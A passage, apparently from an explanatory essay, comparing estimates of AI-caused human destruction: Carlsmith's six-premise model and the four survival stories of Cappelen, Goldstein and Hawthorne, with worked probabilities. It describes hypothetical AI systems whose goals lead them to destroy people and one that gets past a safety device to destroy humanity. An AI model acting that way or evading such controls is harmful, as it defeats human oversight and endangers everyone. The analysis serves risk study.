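| All six | 5.1% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

Someone might choose the lower figures because they think training usually gets goals roughly right and people would contain the exceptions, or the higher ones because the summer of 2026 shook them. Neither choice would be obviously unreasonable, but the resulting answers differ by a factor of 42.

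Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022, a year after publishing it, he raised it to above 10%.

Carlsmith's fifth premise ends with people permanently losing power, which they might survive. Turning his result into a chance of extinction would require a seventh premise, that the systems in control then let everyone die. If that premise had a 50% chance of being true, his original 5.1% would become about 2.6%.

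### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would save humanity. They think sceptics get an easy ride when they only have to find fault with stories of destruction, and should have to say which story of survival they believe. There are four:

- Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
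- People build it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy them.
- Its goals do, but people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each story a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. The pessimist's answer is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only by a factor of nine.

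Cappelen and colleagues find the optimist's confidence unreasonable because every story of how humanity survives has serious problems. Bans require rivals to stop together, and AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources. Cappelen and colleagues are most doubtful about detecting and disabling dangerous systems, because small risks add up over time. If the chance of failure is 0.1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years is about 63%.

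That calculation assumes that people never reduce the yearly risk. If they halved it after every century, the total would be only about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues expect more powerful systems to bring new dangers faster than old safeguards can adapt, at least some of the time. They may be right, but the total depends almost entirely on assumptions about centuries that nobody can foresee.

They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. That is similar to Carlsmith's original figure, but it covers the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and their "destruction" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy.

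The number of steps also affects the answer, even when nothing about AI changes. Someone with no opinion, who assigns 50% to every step, gets 6.25% from the four stories but only 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises.

They also suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful AI systems, as well as trying to prevent accidents. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and ten years later one of them gets past the device and destroys humanity.

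Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is no reason to let a particular accident happen, since preventing it may barely change the chance of a ban. Experience with other technologies supports that caution. The *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the use of passenger airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The attack on Hugging Face was an alarming warning that hurt nobody, and OpenAI responded with pauses that it later ended.
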